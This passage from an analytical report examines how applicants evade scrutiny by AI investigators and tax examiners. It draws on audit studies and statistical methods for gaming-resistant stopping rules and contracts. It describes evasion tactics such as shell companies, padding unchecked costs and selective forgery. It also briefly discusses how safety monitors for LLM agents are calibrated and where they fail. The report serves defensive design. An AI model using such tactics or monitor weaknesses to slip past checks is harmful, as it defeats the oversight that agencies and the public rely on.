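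Public agencies also often have to give reasons for a refusal, so that people can correct errors or appeal. A forger can learn what to fix next time from a useful reason, such as a payslip that contradicts the payroll database. The risk is worth accepting because honest applicants otherwise can't defend themselves. Giving reasons matters less for the stopping rule, which does harm when it ends a search in approval, because approved applicants seldom need to know which checks the investigator skipped.

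### Should applicants know when a check is due?

An agency can announce how often it checks without announcing when. Suppose a licence holder files three monthly returns and would like to falsify one, and the agency can inspect only one. The holder loses twice as much if caught as it gains if the fraud succeeds. If the agency always inspects the third return, the holder will falsify an earlier one.

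In von Stengel's solution for an inspector who can commit, the agency inspects the first return with probability one in five. If it hasn't used its inspection by the second return, it inspects that one with probability one in four, and if it still hasn't used it by the third, it inspects that one for certain. The holder stays honest as long as an inspection may still come. But in 40% of cases the agency uses its inspection before the last month, and the holder can see this and then cheat safely.

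If the holder couldn't see inspections, the agency could pick one of the three months at random. A false return would then succeed two times in three. With a penalty of twice the gain, the holder would break even on average, and a slightly heavier penalty would deter the fraud.

So it can help to publish the rate of checks but hide whether a given applicant has been checked. An AI investigator can do this when it consults a bank or a tax database without contacting the applicant. If it asks the applicant for documents, the applicant will know about the check, and the agency should then keep some chance of a second one.

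### Promising to reject at a deadline

An agency can also commit to an end date for the search. *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence* (Honryo, 2026) models a regulator that waits for favourable evidence about a product, such as a successful drug trial. Some applicants know that their product is bad, while the others believe, usually correctly, that theirs is good. Evidence arrives at random if the product is good and never arrives if it is bad, and waiting costs both sides money.

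Suppose half of the potential applicants know their product is bad. The other half are hopeful, and 95% of them have a good product. Evidence for a good product arrives at a rate of 50% a month. Approval is worth 100 to any applicant. The regulator gains 100 from approving a good product and loses 100 from approving a bad one. For each month of waiting, the regulator loses 5, a hopeful applicant loses 10 and one who knows their product is bad loses 8. The table gives the results from Honryo's formulas.

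| Regulator's policy | Latest decision (months) | Applicants with known bad products who apply | Regulator's payoff per potential applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 5.9 | 12% | 39.2 |
| Deadline, but no promise about the decision | 3.0 | 27% | 31.3 |
| Promise to reject at the deadline without evidence | 8.7 | 0% | 41.1 |

A regulator that hasn't committed to a rule in advance sometimes approves a product before any evidence arrives. That chance attracts some applicants with bad products, who gradually drop out as their costs mount. A short deadline on its own makes things worse, because more of them apply and they have less time to drop out. If the regulator commits to never approving without evidence, applicants with bad products have nothing to wait for and don't apply. The regulator can then wait longer for evidence from the others.

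The promise works less well when evidence arrives slowly or waiting is expensive for applicants. If waiting cost hopeful applicants more than 47.5 a month in this example, they wouldn't apply either, and the regulator would have nothing to approve. Honryo finds that it would be even better to approve some products at random without evidence, just rarely enough to keep bad applicants out. He thinks no real agency could adopt this policy, because the agency couldn't justify such approvals to the public.

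Real deadlines often come without a promise to reject. The FDA aims to review a standard drug application within ten months and a priority one within six. Honryo cites work by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, who found that approvals cluster just before these dates and that drugs approved then have more safety problems later. His model doesn't explain the clustering, and he suggests pressure inside the agency may be responsible.

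Honryo also assumes that a bad product can never produce favourable evidence, which rules out forgery. If applicants can forge evidence, a promise to reject any product without favourable evidence makes forgery more attractive, because it becomes the only way to get a bad product approved. Boleslavsky's promise to believe every report would not help against such applicants, so the regulator would also have to give some favourable reports a deep review.

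## What do tax audits show about evasion under scrutiny?

The review rates in the last section use invented numbers and assume that applicants calculate well. Tax audits offer the best evidence of how real people respond to checks. Tax agencies deal with millions of people who have real money at stake, and some agencies audit a random sample of returns, which can reveal evasion by people nobody suspected. A tax return also resembles an application, because taxpayers describe their own circumstances and the agency checks their description against other records.

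Most tax studies record whom the agency audited and what the examiners found, but not when the examiners stopped looking, so they provide little direct evidence about stopping rules. Economists also usually count any under-reporting as evasion, whether or not it was deliberate, so evasion rates include honest mistakes and don't measure gaming alone.

### Evasion where nobody else reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

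Evasion depended heavily on whether anyone besides the taxpayer had reported the income. Employers and banks send the Danish tax agency their own figures, which researchers call third-party reporting. In the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the evasion rate is 0.3% for income that third parties report and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. Third parties report 95% of all income. These figures imply that people evade tax on about 2% of their income, and that nearly nine tenths of this evasion involves the 5% that nobody else reports.

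The agency randomly assigned audits but not types of income, so people with a lot of self-reported income may be more willing to cheat, which could explain part of the difference. But *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a 2010 summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the low overall evasion rate more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance.

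The finding supports the prediction that applicants will lie mainly about things the investigator can't check against an outside source. It should carry over well to an AI investigator if the outside source sends its records directly to the agency. A payslip the applicant uploads is closer to self-reported income, because the applicant could have forged or altered it. If AI makes forgery easier, uploaded documents become less reliable, but records sent directly by the employer don't unless the applicant controls the employer.

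In the working paper, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) report that people who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income afterwards. Letters threatening an audit also raised it, and raised it more when they gave a higher probability of an audit. This supports publishing the rate of deep reviews, since people responded to the stated probability. But the letters came from an agency that had just carried out thousands of audits. Applicants may respond less to an announced rate if they have never heard of anyone getting a deep review.

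### What random audits miss at the top

A random audit reveals only what the examiner is able to find. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 105,167 random audits of US individual tax returns for 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 from the top 1% of earners. The examiners found that taxpayers had failed to report 4.0% of their true income. The rate was 4–5% across most of the income distribution but only 0.6% for the top 0.01% of earners.

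Either the top 0.01% were unusually honest or the examiners missed most of what they hid. Guyton and colleagues first compared the random audits with ordinary ones, for which the IRS picks returns that look suspicious. From 2007 to 2013, the IRS audited about 17% of the top 0.01% each year, and examiners recommended an average of $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed, whereas examiners had found less than 0.05% in the random audits.

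The random audits include so few people with such high incomes that chance alone could explain this gap. But chance alone can't explain it if we assume that the ordinary audits, which reached only a sixth of the group, found at most half of the group's evasion.

More direct evidence came from a crackdown on hidden foreign accounts that began in 2008. Investigations of foreign banks pushed many Americans to disclose accounts they had concealed. Guyton and colleagues compiled two lists of people who had probably been evading tax. One contains 50,020 people who joined a disclosure programme. The other contains 31,752 people who first reported tax-haven accounts, with a total of $124 billion, between 2009 and 2011.

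The IRS had randomly audited some of these people before they disclosed their accounts. Examiners began checking specifically for foreign accounts with the audits for 2009. After that, they audited 41 people who later appeared on the second list and flagged fewer than five for failing to report an account. Guyton and colleagues also looked at everyone who first reported a foreign account in those years, including accounts outside tax havens. The IRS had randomly audited 187 of these people before they disclosed, and had again flagged fewer than five.

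These numbers are small, and they exclude people whom an audit had already forced to comply. So Guyton and colleagues also looked at the whole random sample, where examiners very rarely found hidden accounts at any income level. Yet nearly 7% of everyone in the top 0.01% appears on one of the two lists, which cover only people who came forward.

### The return that examiners did not open

Examiners could have found some of the evasion, but they rarely looked for it. Many US businesses are pass-throughs, which pay no corporate income tax. Each files its own return and allocates its profit to its owners, who report their shares on their individual returns. An owner can copy that share correctly and still pay too little if the business understated its profit.

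To find under-reporting in a pass-through business's return, the examiner has to open that return as well as the owner's. In the random audits, examiners did this for fewer than 5% of owners. When they found under-reporting in the business's return, it averaged more than 70% of the income. These cases made up a quarter of the pass-through under-reporting cases that examiners detected, but 58% of the amount under-reported. Some of this may reflect good judgement, since examiners probably opened the returns that looked worst.

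A separate set of random audits avoids that problem. The IRS audited 4,515 returns for 2003 and 2004 from S corporations, a common type of pass-through. Guyton and colleagues estimate from these audits that S corporations left out 19.5% of their true profit. The audits of individuals found 4.6% of partnership and S-corporation income missing. Inflated deductions accounted for 69% of the profit that S corporations left out.

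The S-corporation audits probably missed some evasion too. They found that large companies owned by the top 0.1% of earners left out only about 5% of profit. But high-income owners of large S corporations were the most likely to use micro-captive insurance, in which a business deducts payments to an insurer that its owner controls in a country without income tax. The IRS reviewed these arrangements and judged most of them abusive.

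This is the best field evidence for two tactics described earlier: making the next check harder and keeping the damaging fact where the investigator won't look. The individual return looked clean because the fraud was in another file. The investigator in the running example makes the same mistake when it approves an applicant after three easy checks without opening the bank records.

Business owners can also control the documents that appear to confirm their tax returns. A pass-through business sends the IRS a statement of each owner's share, which looks like third-party reporting. But in 2017, 66% of S corporations had only one owner, who could largely decide what the statement contained. An AI investigator would therefore learn very little from finding that the statement matched the owner's tax return. It should first find out who controls the business.

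### How large is the correction?

Guyton and colleagues show that random audits miss evasion by the highest earners, but can only estimate how much. They added hidden offshore and pass-through income to the audit results under three sets of assumptions. The middle set assumes that Americans held $1,058 billion in tax havens in 2007, that 95% of it was hidden, and that pass-through businesses failed to report 20% of their business income.

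| Estimate | Share of true income that the top 1% left out | Share of all unreported income that belongs to the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits only | 2.3% | 11.4% |
| Low correction | 5.6% | 20.7% |
| Middle correction | 9.2% | 33.0% |
| High correction | 14.9% | 44.2% |

The size of the correction also depends on the starting point. Official US estimates already adjust for differences in how much examiners find. The adjustment assumes that examiners receive cases more or less at random and that the best ones find everything, so the IRS can estimate what it would have found had the best examiners done all the audits. With this adjustment, the middle correction raises the share of income that the top 1% left out from 12.4% to 17.1%, a much smaller increase than from 2.3% to 9.2%. An earlier version of the paper, by Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), similarly put the increase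 in the top 1%'s unreported income at 50%.

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter argued in 2021 that the estimates were biased upwards. One of their objections was to the adjustment for under-reporting that examiners missed, which at that time multiplied most of the amounts examiners had found by a similar factor. People caught with large amounts probably had a thorough examiner who missed little, so applying a similar factor to them exaggerates their evasion.

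Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, replied that the opposite error also occurs. They imagined that 10% of examiners find all the evasion in the returns they audit and the other 90% find a fifth of it. Overall, the examiners find 28% of evasion, so the average multiplier needed to correct for what they miss is about 3.6. That is far too high for taxpayers who had a thorough examiner, for whom the correct multiplier is 1, but too low for everyone else, for whom it is 5. Which error matters more at the top depends on facts that nobody has measured. Reck and colleagues found that Auten and Splinter's alternative reduced estimated evasion by the top 1%, and they accepted that their own method might overstate it.

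The dispute later became part of a larger one about inequality. In a reply published in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter agreed with his opponents that audit data imply little change in the top 1%'s share of income, but objected that their method still raises that share. Guyton and colleagues answer that the audit data are flawed because they leave out offshore and pass-through evasion.

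The disagreement is about how much offshore and pass-through evasion random audits miss. According to Reck and colleagues, Auten and Splinter's comment does not dispute that the audits miss a substantial amount. An agency that wants to protect its stopping rule therefore doesn't need to settle the disagreement.

The shared conclusion weakens a safeguard recommended earlier, reopening a random sample of approved files, because random selection makes the sample representative but doesn't help reviewers detect fraud. In the running example, the agency approved about 120 fraudulent applicants in the first year, and a full re-examination of a random tenth of its approvals would find about 12 of them. If the reviewers detect only a third of the fraud in the sample, they will find about four. The agency will then estimate that it approved about 40 fraudulent applicants, a third of the true number.

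The agency could borrow the comparison between examiners by giving the same approved files to several AI investigators, or to an AI investigator and an experienced person, and seeing how much more the best one finds. This would cost far less than using human examiners alone. But the comparison can't reveal fraud that all of them miss, which Guyton and colleagues think is why the official adjustment misses most offshore evasion.

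### Why more audits can encourage better hiding

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern at the top by supposing that people can pay a fixed cost to make their evasion harder to detect. A shell company costs about the same no matter how much money it hides, so it makes sense mainly for people with a lot to hide.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a company costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of detection from 40% to 5%, and that anyone caught pays the missing tax plus an equal penalty. The company then saves its owner an expected 0.35 × 2 = 70 cents per dollar of tax evaded, so it is worth buying for anyone evading more than about $71,000 in tax.

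If the agency doubled its audits without improving them, the two chances of detection would become 80% and 10%. The company would save its owner $1.40 per dollar, and the break-even point would fall to about $36,000. More people would give up evading, but more of those who continued would hide it well. Guyton and colleagues make the same point about the United States, where high earners face more audits and so have more reason to pay for concealment that audits don't detect.

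AI could change this calculation by making evasion cheaper to hide. If it cut the cost of setting up and documenting a convincing company from $50,000 to $5,000, hiding would be worthwhile for anyone evading more than about $7,100 in tax. Methods once practical only for the very rich could then spread to ordinary applicants, so an agency shouldn't assume that small claims involve only simple fraud. The tax data predate this possibility, so they may understate how well applicants to an AI investigator will hide.

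### Correcting one figure and changing another

What applicants do after the investigator finds something also matters. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax agency emailed almost 8,000 notices asking companies to amend their returns because they had reported less revenue than customers, banks and other sources had reported for them. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) compared the companies' returns before and after the notices. They had no randomly chosen control group, but companies that got no notice hardly ever amended old returns, so the notices very probably caused the changes.

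Finding a discrepancy achieves little if the applicant can ignore it. Most companies ignored the notice, and 11–19% filed an amendment, depending on the round. Some emails never arrived, but the agency also couldn't prosecute a company for failing to respond unless it had delivered the notice by hand, which was too expensive.

When the notice stated the outside figure for revenue, companies that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy, and more than a third of those that amended matched the figure exactly. But across all the rounds, companies also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue.

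Suppose the agency told a company that it had left out $100,000 in revenue. On average, the company would add about $93,000 in revenue and $89,000 in costs, so its taxable profit would rise by about $3,700. Companies had to share 15% of their profit with employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so the agency would collect about $800. It would have collected $21,250 if the company had added the full $100,000 and no costs.

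Some of the added costs may have been real, since Carrillo and colleagues found that companies sometimes leave out genuine costs, perhaps to look smaller and avoid attention. But honest corrections probably don't explain the whole pattern. Of the companies that raised their revenue, 38% had originally reported none. The added costs closely matched the added revenue even when the amounts ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies also favoured costs that are hard to verify, and the line they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs".

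This is strong evidence that applicants shift to unchecked items. Carrillo and colleagues also cite work by Dean Yang showing that when the Philippines acted against one way of avoiding customs duty, importers moved to another. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) cites a study by Joel Slemrod and colleagues, which found that when card companies began to report sales to the US tax agency, small businesses reported higher expenses and their taxable income barely changed. Since this happened in the US, weak enforcement can't be the whole explanation.

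An AI investigator assigned to resolve a discrepancy in revenue could easily close the case once the revenue matches, even if the applicant has regained nearly all the money by claiming new costs. After any correction, it should recalculate the decision as a whole and check whatever else the applicant changed. Checking the new costs is harder because outside records may cover only part of them, as they did in Ecuador. AI could read the invoices with little effort, but applicants could also use AI to help write them.

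In the first round of notices, the agency told companies only that it had found a discrepancy, not how large it was. Companies that raised their reported revenue did so by just 36 cents per dollar of discrepancy, so they either didn't know how much the agency knew or hoped it knew less. The rounds took place at different times, so comparing them isn't a clean experiment, but the difference is very large.

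If an investigator tells the applicant the outside figure, it gets a more complete correction on that item but also reveals exactly how much to admit. If it asks an open question first, a partial admission can show that the applicant is still hiding something. An honest applicant may also report less than the outside figure, for example because the figure is wrong, so the investigator should show its evidence before it refuses anyone.

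### Staying just below a threshold

Spain's tax agency has a special unit for companies with annual revenue above €6 million. Tax rates don't change at this threshold, but the unit has more auditors per company. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez examined whether companies keep their reported revenue below the threshold, using accounts from 1995 to 2007 that cover more than 80% of registered companies with revenue of €3–9 million.

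Normally the number of companies falls smoothly as revenue rises. If many more than expected report just under €6 million, some must be staying below that threshold on purpose, which economists call bunching. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that companies near the threshold reduced their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or about 1.6%. That average includes many companies that made no reduction, and those that bunched reduced their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000.

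A company could stay below the line by selling less or by underreporting its sales. As revenue crossed above the line, the share spent on materials fell sharply and the share spent on wages rose. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez argue that both shares would have risen if companies had only cut production. The pattern suggests that some companies below the line misreported their accounts, since they can save tax by overstating materials and understating wages. Companies above the line also reported taxable profits of about 6% of revenue, compared with 5% below it, and this gap persisted well away from the line.

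Bunching was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops and restaurants. Companies that sell to other companies leave more of a paper trail, so extra auditors are a greater threat to them. In the published version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) also conclude that auditors and traceable records make each other more effective. An AI investigator should therefore be more effective where it has outside records to follow.

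Applicants probably respond to any known threshold in the same way, whether the investigator is a person or an AI. Spain's threshold determined how closely the agency monitored companies, not when it closed a particular case, but a rule that gives small claims a shorter search creates the same incentive.

The deep reviews from the last section show how costly such a step can be. There, forging a file costs 20, a review detects 60% of forgeries, and the penalty is 300. A review rate of about 14% deters forgery of a claim worth 50, and a rate of 33% deters one worth 100. Suppose the agency applies 14% to every claim below 100 and 33% to the rest. Someone who forges a claim for 99 then expects to gain

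$99 - 20 - 0.6 \times 0.14 \times (99 + 300) \approx 45$

so forgers will all claim just under 100. The agency can avoid this by raising the review rate gradually with the size of the claim, which gives 33% at 99 as well. It must still link related applications, or forgers will split one large claim into several small ones.

If checks take few resources, an agency can also examine small claims as closely as large ones. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that Spain would gain substantially by extending close monitoring to smaller companies. Their estimate is for extra auditors working with existing records, so it supports using AI for this only if the AI's checks are about as good as an auditor's.

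### When do examiners stop?

None of these studies reports how long an examiner spent on a case or why the examiner closed it, so they can't show whether evasive taxpayers make examiners give up sooner. The pass-through audits provide the closest evidence because they show where the search usually ended.

Guyton and colleagues learned from experts that whether an examiner opens a business's books depends mainly on audit procedures and the type of business, and much less on who the examiner is. Examiners usually opened the books of small, simple businesses whose owners had the records to hand, but very rarely opened those of large businesses, where most of the income is. A stopping rule would produce the same pattern if it took account of the effort of the next check but was based on too low an estimate of its value. But the owners of large businesses may have had good business reasons for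 their complicated structures, so the pattern doesn't show that they chose those structures to exhaust the examiner.

Reck and colleagues report that the most thorough examiners in the random audits found about three times as much under-reporting as the average examiner. If examiners received similar cases, the typical audit missed much of the under-reporting. But the thorough examiners may have found more because they knew better where to look, not because they searched longer. Some may also have been too aggressive, since the figures are examiners' initial recommendations, before any appeal.

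To measure the effect of stopping, an agency would have to randomly pick some cases that examiners were ready to close, continue the search, and record what it found. This would be expensive with human examiners and could annoy taxpayers. An AI investigator can log every check and can often continue without contacting the applicant. The agency could then see what each further check found and whether missed evidence was more common in files with certain features, such as an early concession or many overlapping documents. The extra checks must include records that the investigator doesn't normally open, or the test will repeat the mistake of the US random audits.

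### Fewer auditors and cheaper checks

US audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, as the IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following workforce reductions, Treasury watchdog finds*. The fall doesn't measure any change in evasion, which can rise while audits find less of it. It also doesn't include tax that people may stop paying as they notice that audits have become rarer, which the Danish results suggest some would do.

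The audits most relevant to hidden income were already rare. Guyton and colleagues report that the audit rate for pass-through businesses fell by more than 80% from 2011 to 2019, to about 0.05%. In 2019, the rate for individuals with incomes up to $25,000 was 0.37%, about seven times as high.

Low returns from auditing pass-throughs don't explain this. Guyton and colleagues cite an estimate by Hess and colleagues that each dollar spent auditing partnerships brings in $10 for simple ones and $20 for those owned through several layers of other entities. These are averages for cases the IRS chose to audit, so the next case might yield less. But they suggest the IRS stopped auditing well before further audits were no longer worthwhile.

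Guyton and colleagues argue that when sophisticated evasion makes it more expensive to recover money from the rich, an agency with a fixed budget may do best to audit fewer of them, and may even audit more people with low incomes instead. An AI investigator with a limit on spending per case could also close complicated files early and concentrate on simple ones, where the applicants are often poorer and the sums smaller. An agency can watch for this by comparing how much money further checks recover in each kind of file.

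AI could greatly reduce the time and expertise needed for some of the neglected work, such as tracing a partnership's profit through several layers of owners. The IRS already holds many of the returns, and software can follow the profit through them quickly. But the evidence of offshore accounts was not in the IRS's files. One of the most effective tools in the US crackdown was a court-approved summons that made banks hand over information about customers whom the IRS couldn't yet name. An AI investigator would still need the same legal power to see those records.

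## Which guarantees against gaming can be proved?

Tax audits show how people have gamed examiners so far. A proof can also cover tricks nobody has tried, as long as applicants can't do more than the proof assumes. The strongest guarantees apply when applicants can only choose when to stop supplying evidence. If they can copy an honest file completely, no guarantee is possible.

### Applicants who choose when to stop

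A register of tests prevents applicants from hiding bad results, but they can still stop testing after a lucky run. Statisticians can remove that advantage with an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against a null hypothesis, which here is that the applicant is fraudulent. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 at any stopping time, meaning under any rule for stopping that uses only the results so far.

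Wald's running product is an e-process. In this report's example, a clean result multiplies it by 1.8 and an adverse result by 0.2. A fraudulent applicant gets each result half the time, so the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. No rule for when to stop searching can therefore increase the product on average, just as no rule for when to leave a fair casino makes a gambler richer on average.

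Ville's inequality, from 1939, follows from this. If the null hypothesis is true, the evidence $E_t$ satisfies

$P(E_t \ge a \text{ at some time } t) \le 1/a$

A fraudulent applicant who plans to stop as soon as the evidence reaches 20 will succeed at most 5% of the time, however many checks they request. If they succeeded more often, the average evidence at stopping would be above 1, which is impossible. An ordinary test at the 5% level, designed for a fixed number of checks, does not give this protection, because an applicant who can stop after any result will eventually pass by luck.

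The company that tested its device until the agency was only just convinced had to lower the agency's estimate of the chance that the device was unsafe from one in five to one in six. That takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. Under Ville's inequality, up to 80% of unsafe devices can reach that ratio, and 16 of the 20 did. If the agency required a ratio of 20, at most one of the 20 would pass on average. All 80 safe devices would still pass if trials were free, but when trials cost money, companies would abandon some of them.

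### Contracts that make a bad application unprofitable

A low error rate doesn't deter bad applications if approval is valuable enough. In an example from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022), a company can pay $10 million to test a drug it knows to be useless, and the drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, the company loses $5 million on average and stays away. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average and runs the trial. If there are then 20 times as many useless drugs as effective ones, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time, 56% of the approved drugs are useless.

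Their remedy is a contract in which the applicant pays an entry cost $C$, produces evidence, and receives a reward that depends on the strength of the evidence. Bates and colleagues show that an applicant without merit can't expect to profit if and only if every reward on offer, divided by $C$, is an e-value. An e-value, the one-off version of an e-process, is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) explains that if the reward is $C$ times an e-value $E$, the expected profit is $C$ times (the average of $E$, minus 1). For a useless drug, this can't be positive because $E$ averages at most 1.

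Bates and colleagues also prove that these contracts are the safest choice for a regulator that doesn't know how many applicants are bad. The regulator loses nothing under a contract that deters bad applicants, but it would lose on average under one that let them profit if nearly all potential applicants were bad.

They then apply the idea to a simplified version of US drug approval, assuming trials cost $50 million in total. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a useless drug has a 0.0625% chance of approval, so testing one pays only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. If it requires one trial with a stricter threshold, the chance is 0.5% and the break-even value is $10 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the chance is 4.94% and the break-even value is about $1 billion. That last standard is looser than the FDA's usual practice.

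*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends these contracts to applicants who gather evidence over time and can stop whenever they like. The paper calls a contract null-deterring if no applicant without real merit can expect to profit under any stopping strategy. It proves that a contract in which the agency pays a single reward at the end is null-deterring exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

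The simplest such contract has one milestone. Suppose entry costs 100 and the agency pays a reward if the evidence reaches 20. A fraudulent applicant has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, so the agency can offer up to 2,000 without giving that applicant an expected profit. With a reward of 2,000, an honest applicant in the running example eventually reaches 20, after about nine checks on average, and makes a profit of 1,900.

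If the agency pays rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots$ at several evidence levels $a_1, a_2, \dots$, they must satisfy

$\dfrac{r_1}{a_1} + \dfrac{r_2}{a_2} + \dots \le C$

For example, it could pay 200 when the evidence reaches 5, another 300 at 10 and another 600 at 20, because 200/5 + 300/10 + 600/20 = 100. A successful applicant then gets 1,100 instead of 2,000, but receives the first payment earlier. The total is lower because the agency can't take a payment back if the evidence later weakens.

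A refund agency can't choose the reward, but it can use the same formula to set its threshold. If a false claim is worth 2,000 and costs 100 to prepare, the evidence must reach 20, which takes six clean results in a row. If AI cut the cost of preparing a claim to 1, the evidence would have to reach 2,000, which takes 13 in a row. The agency could charge a fee instead, but many honest benefit claimants couldn't afford it.

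### Why altered evidence breaks the guarantee

Bates and colleagues assume that the applicant takes no hidden action that affects the outcome. Suppose, as before, that forgery raises a fraudulent applicant's share of clean results from 50% to 85%. The average multiplier per check is then 0.85 × 1.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 1.56 instead of 1. After ten checks the expected evidence is about 85, and the applicant is certain to reach 20 eventually. The applicant then receives 2,000 from a contract meant to deter fraud, after spending 100 plus the cost of the forgeries.

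The guarantee also fails if applicants can leave out unfavorable results, as those who tried several accountants could. The investigator must therefore know about every check before its result comes in.

The probabilities must also be right. If fraudulent applicants actually get clean results 60% of the time without forging, the average multiplier is 1.16 and the guarantee fails again. A language model's guess at these probabilities is therefore not good enough. *E-valuator* (2025) offers a possible substitute. It builds an e-process from the scores that a separate checker gives to an AI agent's unfinished work, after learning from a small set of past runs how the scores of successful and unsuccessful runs differ.

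*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that setting the threshold from past runs gives a weaker guarantee than the exact one. The error rate stays within the limit for most samples of past runs, but not all. In exchange, the threshold can be less conservative and catch more failures. An agency could calibrate its investigator on closed cases in the same way. But the guarantee would cover only future applicants who resemble past ones, so it wouldn't cover a fraudulent applicant who learns a new trick. Undetected fraud among the closed cases would also distort the calibration.

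### Applicants who can forge a few results

Suppose an agency requires five clean results in a row, which only 3% of fraudulent applicants get by luck. If the agency thinks up to two results may be forged, it can demand seven, so that at least five are real. This lowers honest applicants' chance of an unbroken clean run from 59% to 48%.

This keeps the 3% rate only if the forger has to choose which two results to forge before knowing how the real ones would turn out. But most applicants know what is in their own bank statements, so a fraudulent one can replace only the bad results. He then passes if no more than two of the seven are bad, which is true of 23% of fraudulent applicants. To bring the rate back below 3%, the agency has to demand 12 clean results in a row, which only 28% of honest applicants would get.

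Counting results works when all checks are equally informative, but when they aren't, one forgery can decide the case. Suppose half of honest applicants can show a certain certificate but only one in a thousand fraudulent applicants can. The certificate then has a likelihood ratio of 500, so a single forged one takes the evidence far beyond a threshold of 20.

*A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) caps each likelihood ratio from above and below before multiplying, to keep a small minority of observations from overriding the majority. With an upper cap of 3, the certificate counts as 3, and the investigator needs at least three favourable items to reach 20. The lower cap protects honest applicants, because one wrong database entry can no longer outweigh an otherwise good file.

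The right caps depend on how much forging the agency wants to withstand. Suppose 10% of results could be arbitrary. A fraudulent applicant might then get clean results up to 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55% of the time, and an honest one as little as 0.9 × 90% = 81% of the time. Huber's test uses the likelihood ratios for this worst case, which are 0.81/0.55 = 1.47 for a clean result instead of 1.8, and 0.19/0.45 = 0.42 for an adverse one instead of 0.2.

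Huber didn't explain how to choose a threshold for a given error rate. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) solves this by rescaling the capped ratios so that their product is an e-process. The guarantee covers forgers who look at all earlier results before deciding what to forge next. It also covers forgers who replace only adverse results, raising their share of clean ones from 50% to 60%. In the running example, the rescaled ratios are 1.40 for a clean result and 0.40 for an adverse one, which average 1 when 60% of results are clean.

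An applicant now needs nine clean results in a row to reach 20, up from six, and honest applicants need about 15 checks on average, up from nine. These caps are set for the worst case. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) develops a sequential procedure that adapts to the data, for evidence that can take only a limited number of values.

The method works only if the forged share is less than half the total variation distance between honest and fraudulent results. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two groups. In the running example it is 90% − 50% = 40 percentage points, so the forged share must stay below 20%. At 20%, forgery could raise a fraudulent applicant's rate of clean results from 50% to 70%, and corruption in the other direction could lower an honest applicant's rate from 90% to 70%, so the investigator could not tell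 them apart.

The limit also applies to each check separately. An applicant who is certain to forge the first two documents breaks the limit even if every later document is real. An agency could meet the limit by drawing each check at random from a large pool in which the applicant could have forged at most a tenth of the records. It would also have to count documents with the same origin as one result, or the false consensus that misled agents in SearchGEO would defeat the caps too.

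### Applicants who choose how much to reveal

Applicants who can't forge anything can still withhold information. Some guarantees for this case come from the prophet inequality, which compares a searcher who sees options one at a time with a prophet who knows all the values in advance and takes the best. The searcher knows how each option's value is distributed, but has to accept or reject the option before seeing the next. By accepting the first option above a suitable threshold, such as half of the prophet's average, the searcher can get at least half of that average, on average.

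In *Intrinsic Robustness of Prophet Inequality to Strategic Reward Signaling*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2024) assume that each option belongs to someone who wants it chosen and decides what to disclose about it. They prove that the same threshold still gets at least $(1-1/e)/2$, or about 32%, of the prophet's average. If all the options have the same distribution, a different threshold gets at least half.

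For example, suppose nine firms compete for one grant, and each project is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. The best of the nine is worth 90 on average, so the agency sets its threshold at half that, 45. If it could see each project's value, it would get about 72 on average. But an unknown project is worth 50 on average, which is already above the threshold, so the first firm reveals nothing and wins. The agency then gets 50 on average, which is more than the promised half of 90, even though it has learned nothing about the projects.

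The threshold that Tang and colleagues recommend for identical options is about 63 in this example. To meet it, a firm has to reveal something, but it only needs to disclose whether its project is worth more than about 25, because projects above that level are worth 63 on average. The agency gets about 63. A higher threshold therefore makes firms reveal more, although each still reveals only enough to meet it.

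These results fit a competition for one prize better than an investigation of one applicant. They also assume that firms never lie and that the agency knows how each firm decides what to disclose.

Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026), in *Designing persuasive experiments*, propose regulating the research plan instead. The regulator sets a minimum expected benefit to society, and the company chooses the plan it likes best among those that meet it. In the device example, the company's plan was worth nothing to the agency. If the agency demands a plan worth at least 10 per device and trials are free, the company has to keep testing until the chance of an unsafe device falls to about 7%. Out of 100 devices, the agency then approves 86, of which 6 are unsafe, instead of 96, of which 16 are unsafe.

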